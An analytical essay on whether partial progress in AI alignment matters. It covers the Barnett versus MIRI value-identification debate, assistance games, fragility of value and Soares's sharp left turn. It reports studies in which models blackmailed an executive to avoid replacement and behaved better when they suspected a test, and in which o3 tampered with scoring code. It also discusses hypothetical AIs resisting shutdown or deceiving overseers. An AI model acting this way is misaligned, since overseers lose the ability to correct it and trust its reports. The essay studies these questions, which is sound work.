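In the 1990s the computer scientist Gene Spafford made a joke about encryption, which scrambles messages so that nobody can read them on the way. In one version, given in *The Page of Spaf's Analogies*, he said that using encryption on the internet is like hiring an armoured car to carry credit card details from someone who lives in a cardboard box to someone who lives on a park bench. Encryption protected the message in transit, but the computers at each end still needed protection.

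Spafford was right that thieves would target the computers at either end of a connection. In 2013, for example, criminals stole the details of about 40 million cards from the American retailer Target by infecting its tills. Encrypting the connection between a shop and its customers does not prevent that kind of theft. *Another entry in the internet security hall of shame* (Ian G, 2005) quotes the conclusion that the security researcher Steven Bellovin drew from Spafford's joke. Bellovin called communications security "fine", but said that the real problem was information security, which includes the computers at the ends.

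The joke works less well as an argument that encryption was a waste. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep let people in a café take over the Facebook accounts of strangers on the same wireless network, because Facebook encrypted passwords but not the rest of a visit. Encrypting the whole visit put an end to this, and it was worth doing even though nobody had secured the strangers' laptops. So Spafford's comparison supports the claims that encryption is not sufficient and that it mattered less than securing the computers at either end, but it gives no reason to send card details unencrypted.

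### What the cases share, and the cases nobody remembers

In each of these histories, people were right that the partial solution was not sufficient, but that tells us very little about its value. It left some HIV patients who might have waited for a combination of drugs worse off, and it gave Android users a large and immediate benefit. Judging its value each time required asking what would happen to the people, drugs or machines that relied on it before the rest of the solution arrived.

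People were also often wrong about which problems remained. Engineers thought flight needed only a motor. Wright thought the wings were nearly finished, but Langley's wings probably broke. Doctors learned how much leukaemia in the nervous system mattered only after they had dealt with enough of the disease elsewhere. It is much easier now to separate what had been solved from what remained than it was at the time. This should make people cautious about any confident list of what remains in alignment, including lists that make the remaining work look short.

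People in all of these fields could also learn from failure. Manly survived his crash into the Potomac and tried again, and programmers can fix a bug after somebody finds it. The histories are therefore better evidence about AI systems whose mistakes people can survive and correct than about a superintelligence, with which people might get only one attempt.

The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. The story of leukaemia treatment is famous because it ended in cures. Writers rarely choose problems that are still only partly solved, since these make weaker stories. For example, drugs can shrink advanced pancreatic cancer for a while, and decades of combining them have added months to patients' lives but cured very few. A history of that disease would make the case for dismissing partial progress look much stronger.

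There is some bias in the other direction too, because when a dismissal persuades everyone, they abandon the work and nobody finds out what it would have led to. A fairer test would take a list of partial solutions from, say, 1950, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many proved useful. Without such a count, we can't tell from a handful of famous cases how often partial progress is useful. But one case is enough to refute the claim that it is never useful while another part of the problem remains.

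## Does it count that AI knows what people want, if it may not care?

The fullest example of the dismissal in alignment is the dispute over *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay that AI researcher Matthew Barnett published in October 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and people were arguing about whether its good behaviour should make MIRI's researchers less pessimistic. Barnett thought it should. The MIRI researchers he criticised, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, disagreed at length in the comments, where the argument continued into 2025.

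Much of the debate concerned three abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tidying robot finds a phone on the floor. It may understand that the family wouldn't want the phone in the recycling. It may also give a true answer to anyone who asks what the family would want. And it may act on that understanding by leaving the phone alone. A robot could have the first two abilities and still throw the phone away.

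### Barnett's four steps

Barnett's argument goes roughly like this:

1. MIRI's researchers used to say that value identification was hard, on top of the difficulty of making an AI care.
2. GPT-4 can judge outcomes about as well as an average person, in a form that people can query.
3. So value identification is turning out to be easier than MIRI said.
4. If one part of alignment is easier than they thought, and the rest is no harder, they should be more optimistic about the whole.

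Barnett thought that near-future models would tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and offered to bet on it. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI not to understand them. In the comments he agreed that inner alignment seemed to be the hard part and that nobody had solved it.

He later explained how the second ability might help with the third. Human values are complicated, so making an AI care about them means getting something complicated into its goals. But in his view, if developers had a function that reliably rated outcomes, they would only need to make the AI care about that function's output, which is much simpler to specify.

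### What MIRI's older texts say

The first step is a claim about history that can be checked against the original texts. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up her photo and sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

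In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects that people have misrepresented the story as proof that MIRI expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting human values. He says it is about how much information those values contain, which matters because all of it has to get into what an AI wants. The story is consistent with this, since the pump has no mind and so can't fail by misunderstanding. But it also fits Barnett's reading, because the user struggles to put a wish into a form the machine can use. With GPT-4, the user could at least have asked for outcomes that the model rates as good for the mother, though that might also go wrong if the pump searched hard enough for a high rating.

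In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) writes that developers must build a system to pursue their intentions, not only to understand them. A system could understand them without acting on them, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception.

But many of the technical problems in the paper are about getting good ratings of outcomes. For example, training examples can mislead. In an old story about machine learning, a program seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden in woods, but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Soares worries that a system given examples of happy people might likewise learn to value anything human-shaped that says it is happy, including puppets. The system could ask its operators about what the examples leave unclear, but it might spend weeks asking about details like wind and hills,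 and the operators might lose interest before it asks whether the people need brains.

GPT-4 can recognize that people need brains without having to ask. Language models have made obvious progress on this problem, which MIRI itself had listed as open. This progress is good evidence for Barnett's first and third steps.

The paper also contains the start of MIRI's reply. Soares notes that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the information it needs, but that it would be hard to design the system to use that information in exactly the right way. Barnett quotes a later version of the paper, where safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replies that this refers to finding the part of an AI's own model that represents someone's preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals, which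 asking a chatbot a question doesn't do.

The third text is a talk Soares gave in 2017. It uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares drew a diagram with two arrows marking the critical work. The first was designing a good process for learning values, and the second was making sure that the part of the system that chooses actions is correctly connected to what that process produces. Barnett takes the arrows as a plain statement that MIRI was worried about both. Bensinger answers that the problem is the broom's goal, not its beliefs, and that even filling a cauldron is hard to turn into a goal that is safe to maximise, however well the broom understands English.

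I think Barnett is right that MIRI's researchers treated specifying values as a problem in its own right. Bensinger recalls that in 2014 they reluctantly adopted the term "value specification" for whatever alignment requires beyond getting an AI to reliably maximise something simple, such as diamonds. They thought of it as "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". MIRI's researchers are right that they never expected a superintelligence to find human values hard to understand, but Barnett agreed with that from the start.

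Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, when it would be too late to use that ability.

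### Whether a chatbot can serve as a value function

Soares's reply challenges the second step. He says the hard part of specifying values is picking out something that would still be good if a very powerful system pursued it as hard as it could. Knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre was never the hard part. Apart from the question of how accurate a value function has to be, Soares also doubts that answers to moral dilemmas are the right kind of information. Much of what people would want from the distant future depends on how they would reflect and change their minds, and their answers to dilemmas contain little information about that.

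Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4, and asked Soares to name something people could do that models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained on nothing written after 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with the indirect schemes that alignment researchers have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He warned that this tested the relevant ability only indirectly.

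Soares also recalled telling people at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. If so, GPT-4's good answers gave him little reason to change his mind, since an observation is evidence for optimism only to the extent that optimists expected it more than pessimists did.

Bensinger objected more simply that people could already find out what is good by asking another person. A program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is also very short, he argued, but nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. Another commenter replied that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system's own thinking.

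Bensinger asked whether the benefit of a model that people can query might be a huge supply of moral judgements without hiring thousands of people. That is a real benefit, because a million judgements would take about 1,100 hours at the pace of the people who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and developers now have AI models supply many of their ratings instead. So such a model is more useful than a telephone, at least for building a training objective, though it doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt that objective as its own.

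### Ball bearings and perpetual motion

Yudkowsky challenged the fourth step in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, saying that producing accurate beliefs is "theoretically straightforward" but shaping preferences is "theoretically hard". He compares getting human values into an AI's predictions to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work.

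This argument adds the premise the dismissal left out, that nobody is likely to solve Y. The comparison to perpetual motion makes that premise sound more certain than it is. Perpetual motion is impossible because it breaks the laws of physics, but no known law prevents people from making an AI care about something, and Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle.

Even on MIRI's own estimates, progress on the easier part should count for something. Soares guessed in the thread that being able to aim an AI at a goal of one's choosing is at least 80% of the problem. Suppose the chance of success is 1%, and read "80% of the problem" as 80% of the difficulty on a logarithmic scale. Then

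$$0.01 = 0.01^{0.2} \times 0.01^{0.8} \approx 0.40 \times 0.025$$

The first factor is the chance of choosing a good goal, and the second is the chance of aiming the AI at it. If GPT-4 had solved the first, the chance of success would rise from 1% to 2.5%. If aiming were 99% of the problem, as in Barnett's caricature of MIRI's view, the chance would rise only to about 1.05%. Someone at MIRI could therefore accept all four of Barnett's steps, become more hopeful, and still think disaster was almost certain.

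There is a better objection to Barnett's idea that X makes Y smaller. Another commenter pointed out that as a model learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to describe in terms of what it knows, including the bad ones. Suppose that training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its chance of being the one the AI ends up with. If the good goal takes $K_g$ bits to describe and a bad one takes $K_b$, the odds are

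$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = 2^{K_b - K_g}$$

If the good goal takes 1,010 bits to describe and the bad one takes 1,000, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the good goal. The odds stay the same if a better model cuts these figures to 30 and 20. Barnett's function helps only if it shortens the description of the good goal more than the descriptions of bad ones.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky pointed out that a function has to exist physically somewhere, for example as a person pressing a button. An AI that cares about the button may drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expected that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than doing it and other AI tools can help. By then they were disagreeing about supervision, which they couldn't settle by rereading essays from 2007.

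Bensinger asked for concrete ways that good language ability would help people control a superintelligence. One commenter suggested making systems think out loud in readable text. Developers now do something close to this, since many models write out their reasoning and monitors search it for signs of misbehaviour. Bensinger doubted that such ideas would solve a major part of the problem, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its behaviour. Still, because machines learned language early, developers have this way to check whether a model cares about what people want.

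### Robots that know they don't know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, proposed a design meant to solve the two problems together. Researchers now call such designs assistance games. A person and a robot share a score determined by the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot assigns probabilities to different guesses about those preferences and updates them by watching what the person does. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, whatever they turn out to be, so learning about them is part of pursuing the goal.

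In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same group showed that such a robot can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the tidying robot finds a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth U to the owner, and the robot isn't sure what U is. It can throw them away, do nothing, or ask and let the owner stop it. If the owner always judges correctly, asking is at least as good as the other two:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

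Say that clearing away junk is worth 10 and losing tax records costs 30.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are junk | Value of throwing them away | Value of asking first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 9.60 | 9.90 | 0.30 |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If interrupting the owner carries a penalty of 0.1, a robot that is 99.9% sure won't ask. This is fine if the robot is right, because nobody wants to be asked before every crisp packet is thrown away. But suppose the designers left out the possibility that people keep old letters for sentimental reasons. Once the robot has ruled out tax records, it becomes certain that a dead parent's letters are junk. When the owner runs for the off switch, the robot concludes that the owner is making a mistake, and it has no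 reason of its own to let itself be switched off.

Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it thinks it can learn from people, it gains nothing by deferring to them. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a dialogue between humans and an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. The humans argue that it should let them shut it down, since they would then fill the universe with things that were definitely the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI really was uncertain about human preferences and wanted to learn them, but only those about colour.

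Ryan Carey made a similar point formally in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In Carey's small examples, a programmer's mistake about the possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

The objection from fully updated deference is different from the dismissal. Someone who calls assistance games useless because nobody knows how to make a neural network adopt the right goal is objecting that Y remains. The fully updated deference objection is that the robot will stop deferring when people most need it to, even if the developers have installed exactly the goal they intended. That would be a flaw in X itself, so progress on Y wouldn't fix it. Defenders have to improve X, for instance by giving the robot such a wide range of guesses that it never rules out the truth.

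X may still have some value even if an objection of this kind succeeds. The robot in the table still asks when it is 90% sure, and its owner may notice from the questions that the robot doesn't know about sentimental value. That would be useful if the company can recall and fix the robot, but much less useful if the robot can learn quickly, stop asking and prevent anyone from changing it.

### Whether models act on the values they state

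The argument about GPT-4 often treated caring as something an AI either does or doesn't do. Vojta Kovařík, another commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought current language models do care about people's preferences. The hard part, in Kovařík's view, is getting powerful AIs to care robustly, so that they care about nothing else, generalise correctly to new situations, and keep caring when they pursue goals much more intensely. Researchers can test some of this on current models.

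The simplest method is to compare what models say about values with what they choose. Shen, Clark and Mitra did this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), using 56 values and eleven social topics in twelve cultures. They asked models how much they agreed with a value in a given situation, and separately had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The choices often didn't match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied with the model and the situation. But a model that picks an action from a description is still only saying what it would do, and people's answers to questionnaires are inconsistent too.

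For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 leading models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the best-known test, the model had a harmless business goal. It then read that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then sent the threat. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

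This is fairly direct evidence that a model can know a value, state it and act against it. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. That makes role-play a less likely explanation, but it also means that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

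Anthropic's next major models raised the same difficulty. Its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described much less misbehaviour in similar tests, but the model also said more often that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with noticing tests, misbehaviour increased somewhat.

Models also act against users' known intentions on tasks that nobody designed to tempt them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring or copying the reference answer. METR caught it cheating in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The models could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains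 much of the difference. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether its actions matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

That result counts partly against Barnett's later position. A year after the essay, he regretted some careless wording and restated his main point, that language models usually do what users mean and don't pursue the literal instruction to an extreme. That holds for the broader set of tasks, where o3 cheated less than 1% of the time. When the score was easy to exploit, however, o3 pursued the stated objective at the expense of the intended one, as people around 2015 had feared. But METR's result also supports Barnett's second step, because o3 could correctly say, when asked, that it had not done what the user wanted. A developer can use such answers to catch cheating, as long as the model keeps answering honestly.

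MIRI's researchers can fairly say that models which know what people want don't reliably do it. Barnett never denied this, and none of the evidence shows that the knowledge is useless. The implications for much more capable systems depend on why models don't always act on what they know. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives AIs a messy set of inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these drives would be catastrophic in a more powerful system. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, thinks this concern "has real force" but finds it less worrying than they do.

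A better test would be to ask each new model to judge an action, put it in a position to take that action, and check whether models' behaviour matches their judgments more closely as they improve. If it did, that would support some of Barnett's optimism, as long as the models weren't just getting better at recognising the test.

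## Is an approximately right account of human values worth anything?

Suppose developers could make an AI pursue any goal they gave it, but their description of human values left out only one thing. The gap would then be in value identification rather than in some other problem. A critic could still dismiss the progress by saying that an account that is 90% right is worthless until somebody supplies the other 10%. Yudkowsky has long defended a view close to this, and it is correct under some conditions.

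### A phone number with one wrong digit

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, describes three minds that each lack only one part of human values, and he thinks each would create a future worth almost nothing. The first lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it hasn't. The third makes real discoveries but puts no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

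The best-known comparison, from MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), is with a phone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to him, and a goal system that is 90% right likewise doesn't deliver 90% of the value. On this view, a series of 10% improvements gains little until developers pass a threshold.

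But someone who has nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number, and knows which position is missing, can reach him in at most ten calls. The comparison supports dismissing partial progress only if the caller gets a single attempt, as Yudkowsky expects will be the case with superintelligence.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective leads to disaster. In their model, the state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes that people care about. Utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ is also continuous and rises with each attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. People give the robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes,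 and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

If the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers, and the world settles into a final state, then every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a covered attribute, and get a higher score.

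This may be harmless if the floors are comfortable. The main theorem concerns the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every $u$. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any such proxy, any omitted attribute $k$ and any $u$, however low, there is a threshold $B$ such that if $b_k$ is below $B$, optimising the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or lower. (If the proxy keeps returning towards its maximum without settling there, utility keeps returning to $u$ or lower.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this guarantee of disaster fails if the set isn't compact for some $u$.

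The theorem proves that, under these conditions, an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage if something it omits can fall far enough. Because the threshold depends on $u$, the theorem doesn't prove that every incomplete objective ruins a world whose floors are already fixed.

A proxy can also look successful for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a system that recommends content to users and can affect four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Its designers include only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from the other two. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair.

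### Thirty units and three goods

The harm from leaving a good out of an account of human values depends on how well the other goods can make up for it. Suppose an AI divides 30 units of resources among three goods, and people would be best off with 10 units of each. If the AI follows a proxy that treats two of the goods correctly but omits the third, it splits the resources 15, 15 and 0.

If value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, the result is $2\sqrt{15} \approx 7.75$, compared with a maximum of $3\sqrt{10} \approx 9.49$, a loss of 18%. If value is the sum of their logarithms, the loss is unlimited, because the logarithm of an amount falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. Square roots suit a third good like chess, since more of the other goods, such as music, might make up for having none of it, while logarithms suit one like water, which no amount of the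 other goods can replace.

| Goods the proxy covers | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.48 | Unlimited loss |
| Two | 7.75 | Unlimited loss |
| All three | 9.49 | 6.91 |

If each good's value is the square root of its amount, a proxy that covers only one of the three goods achieves 58% of the possible value, and each further good adds less than the one before. If the value is logarithmic, covering a second good achieves nothing unless the proxy also covers the third, so the dismissal is right about any proxy that stops at two. The theorem's condition on how low a good's value can fall explains the difference. A square-root value can't fall below zero, which isn't low enough for a disaster, while a logarithmic value has no lower limit.

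Even with logarithms, a crude safeguard helps a lot. If the developers can't say how much the third good matters but can reserve one unit for it, the AI gives 14.5 units to each of the other two goods. That is as good as dividing 17.8 units perfectly.

### Two ways to live with an incomplete objective

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. Suppose there are three goods with 5 units each, another 15 units are unused, and the proxy covers only two of the goods. The robot raises those two to 12.5 units each and leaves the third at 5. If we measure value by adding the square roots of the three amounts, this achieves 98% of the maximum. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy rates the covered goods as people would. The remedy is hard to apply because the robot has to leave alone many things that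 nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for people to check the results regularly and change the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may destroy an omitted good for a negligible gain, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes nothing. Then, if people choose a proxy covering the goods that currently matter most per unit of resources, small steps will improve the world until goods tie for the last place in the proxy. The robot must also work slowly enough for people to react and not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

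Combining the remedies can reach the best possible state if utility is smooth and concave and the resource limit is smooth and convex. One example starts from the bad split of 15, 15 and 0, and each proxy covers only two goods while the robot leaves the third alone. A proxy for the first and third goods gives 7.5, 15 and 7.5. A proxy for the first and second then gives 11.25, 11.25 and 7.5, and another for the first and third gives about 9.4, 11.25 and 9.4. After these three rounds, the square-root value is 99.9% of the best. An approximate account can therefore be very useful to people who can keep correcting it.

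### Leaving out the nose

The proxies discussed so far omit a good entirely, as do Yudkowsky's examples. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that such cases are little evidence about the effects of smaller errors. In the logarithmic example, suppose the proxy includes the third good but gives it half its proper weight. The AI then chooses 12, 12 and 6 units of the three goods, which is as good as dividing 28.6 units perfectly. Even with 1% of the proper weight, the result is as good as dividing 9.6 units perfectly, whereas with zero weight it is no better than having no units at all.

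Grace compares human values to human faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom. AI systems that learn from photographs rarely make mistakes like this. Almost all the faces on a website of AI-generated portraits looked normal, though Grace did once see one made of neon green goo. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, Grace thinks, it might carry out a person's values better than that person does. (Whether language models have already learned them is a separate dispute.)

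People's values also differ, and one person might reach different conclusions after thinking for longer. Handing the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than handing it to another human. A pessimist therefore has to argue that an AI's values will be too far from human values, not just that alignment will be imperfect. Grace says nobody knows how close they need to be, but expects the difference to be very small if developers can avoid deceptive alignment, whereas a deceptive system's real goal could be almost anything.

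Adding something worthless is also less dangerous than omitting something essential. If an AI values paperclips as a fourth good, on the same terms as the other three, it gives 7.5 units to each, and people lose a quarter of the resources under either formula. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that adding a wrong term to a correct utility function will still give a good result if the wrong term is comparatively small, so the fragile part is defining the values. One reader replied that an AI may produce plenty of something it isn't maximising, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. An omitted good could survive if it were a by-product of the others or the AI needed it to produce them. The three-goods example rules this out by making the goods compete for every unit.

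### Searching for the highest score

The usual reply to Grace is that learning to produce typical faces is much easier than building a score that stays accurate when something searches for the highest-scoring image. The image a face detector rates highest may not look like a face.

If the errors are small everywhere, strong optimisation is safe. Suppose the AI's rating of every possible outcome is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The AI can overrate the outcome it picks by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best outcome by at most $\varepsilon$, so its pick is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best.

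But a rating function can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a few cases, and those errors become more dangerous as the AI searches more options. Suppose an AI rates 999,999 of a million options correctly but gives the highest rating to the remaining one, in which somebody has tampered with the cameras so that a miserable household looks happy. If the AI examines a thousand options at random and takes the highest-rated, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing that one, but if it examines all million, it is certain to.

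In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for a formal argument that value is fragile and finds that extremal Goodhart comes closest. The argument is that a slightly wrong utility function may track the true one over familiar options, but a powerful AI searches a much larger space, where the two may no longer be correlated. In that case, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function would be no better, on average, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that a utility function has to be exactly right, because the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

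The argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a pleasant life in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future built to their taste might be nearly worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might ruin the universe for each other, and reading a book might change someone enough to make them unsafe by their own earlier standards. Yudkowsky doesn't take the argument to this extreme. One could avoid these conclusions by assuming that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a "convenient" hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

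Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if given the same power. If so, a general argument that small differences in values destroy all value must be missing something, and whatever protects people from each other's values might also protect them from some AIs' values. But people resemble one another in ways that AIs may not resemble people.

Much therefore depends on whether future AIs will search as hard as the argument assumes. Image generators don't search for the most face-like image possible, and useful AIs might not search for the highest-rated future either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith notes that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, yet still seem reliable enough for real use. AIs with strange motivations might also be reliable enough, though Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous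 to count on that with systems smarter than people.

### Almost right could be worse than completely wrong

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has suggested that a near miss in alignment could be worse than a total failure. An AI that cares only about paperclips has little reason to create creatures that can suffer, whereas an AI with nearly human values might fill the universe with minds, as people wanted, but get wrong what would make their lives good.

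Neither the three-goods example nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can represent this worry, because in both, more of any good is always an improvement. Tomasik's case needs a good that becomes harmful when another is missing. Suppose the value of the future is the number of minds multiplied by the quality of their lives. A thousand minds with a quality of +1 are worth 1,000. If the AI gets the number right but the quality is −1, the total is −1,000, which is worse than the zero we would get with no minds at all.

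Getting the sign of a goal wrong is one way this could happen. In 2019 OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model. The same bug reversed a penalty that normally kept the text natural, so the model stayed fluent while learning to write the sexually explicit text that raters had marked lowest. The researchers slept through the training and noticed only when it had finished.

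The worry also assumes that the AI is powerful enough to act on its mistake at scale, that nobody can correct it, and that a reasonable share of near misses go wrong in this way. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom is a near miss that wastes the future without making anyone suffer. Suppose some research raises the chances of complete success and of a near miss by five percentage points each, and that a hellish future is ten times as bad as a good one is good. If other near misses are worth nothing, the research does more harm than good only if over 10% of near misses are hellish. Nobody knows the actual share, and for someone who thinks the ratio is a thousand to one, the threshold is 0.1%.

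Yudkowsky has suggested giving the first powerful AIs narrow tasks rather than a full description of human values, so that no single error could invert such a description.

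## Does work count if it leaves the hardest problem untouched?

A critic can accept that a result is real and useful but still object that it has nothing to do with the problem that will decide whether people survive advanced AI. Nate Soares made this objection to most of the alignment field in 2022. In June he described a problem he called the sharp left turn. A month later he reviewed other researchers' plans and explained why he thought nearly all of them did not address it.

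### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that somebody will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond what it practised in training. Humans reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. Similarly, the AI might master physics, biotechnology and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He predicts that its good behaviour will not extend in the same way.

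His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and this produced appetites for food and sex. Their descendants became clever enough to understand what selection had favoured, but they kept the appetites and invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

Soares thinks abilities and goals behave differently because there is roughly one way to think well but there are many things to want. Accurate reasoning learned in one setting works in all the others, so different kinds of training push an AI towards the same skills. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers had in mind, since accurate reasoning serves any goal. An AI that wants almost anything also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, so its trained willingness to shut down probably won't last.

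He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many video games and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game. The staff find that it answers moral questions as well as other questions, and they decide that alignment was easy. After the turn, the training that stopped the AI from believing bad situations were unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs are useful. But the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, and the AI begins to deceive people when that helps.

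In this story, measures of alignment keep improving until just before the disaster. Soares admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds in advance.

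### Missing the problem, avoiding it or assuming it away

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares asks whether each plan would help keep an AI directed at a chosen goal through the sharp left turn. He finds three ways that plans fail this test.

One way for work to leave the hardest problem untouched is to miss it, and Soares's example is Truthful AI, a proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others to develop AI systems that don't state falsehoods. People could then ask an AI whether it was plotting against them. Soares objects that nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI directed at any goal, even a simple one like making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is only carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, while truthfulness is harder to define because it depends on what the operators believe and what counts as misleading them. He agrees that a reliably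 truthful AI would be an enormous advance, but only because building it would have required solving the hard problem.

Soares objects that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) assumes the problem away. In ELK, developers train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including anything it isn't telling them. Soares gives two reasons why this might stop working at the turn. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from training, just as most human technology comes from culture rather than genes, so developers couldn't easily train the bad behaviour away. Second, its concepts might become unreadable. He imagines someone who learns to decode animal brains by scanning them throughout evolution, then has to decode a human's thoughts about topology. If the reporting system became clever enough to keep up, developers would need a way to keep that system honest too.

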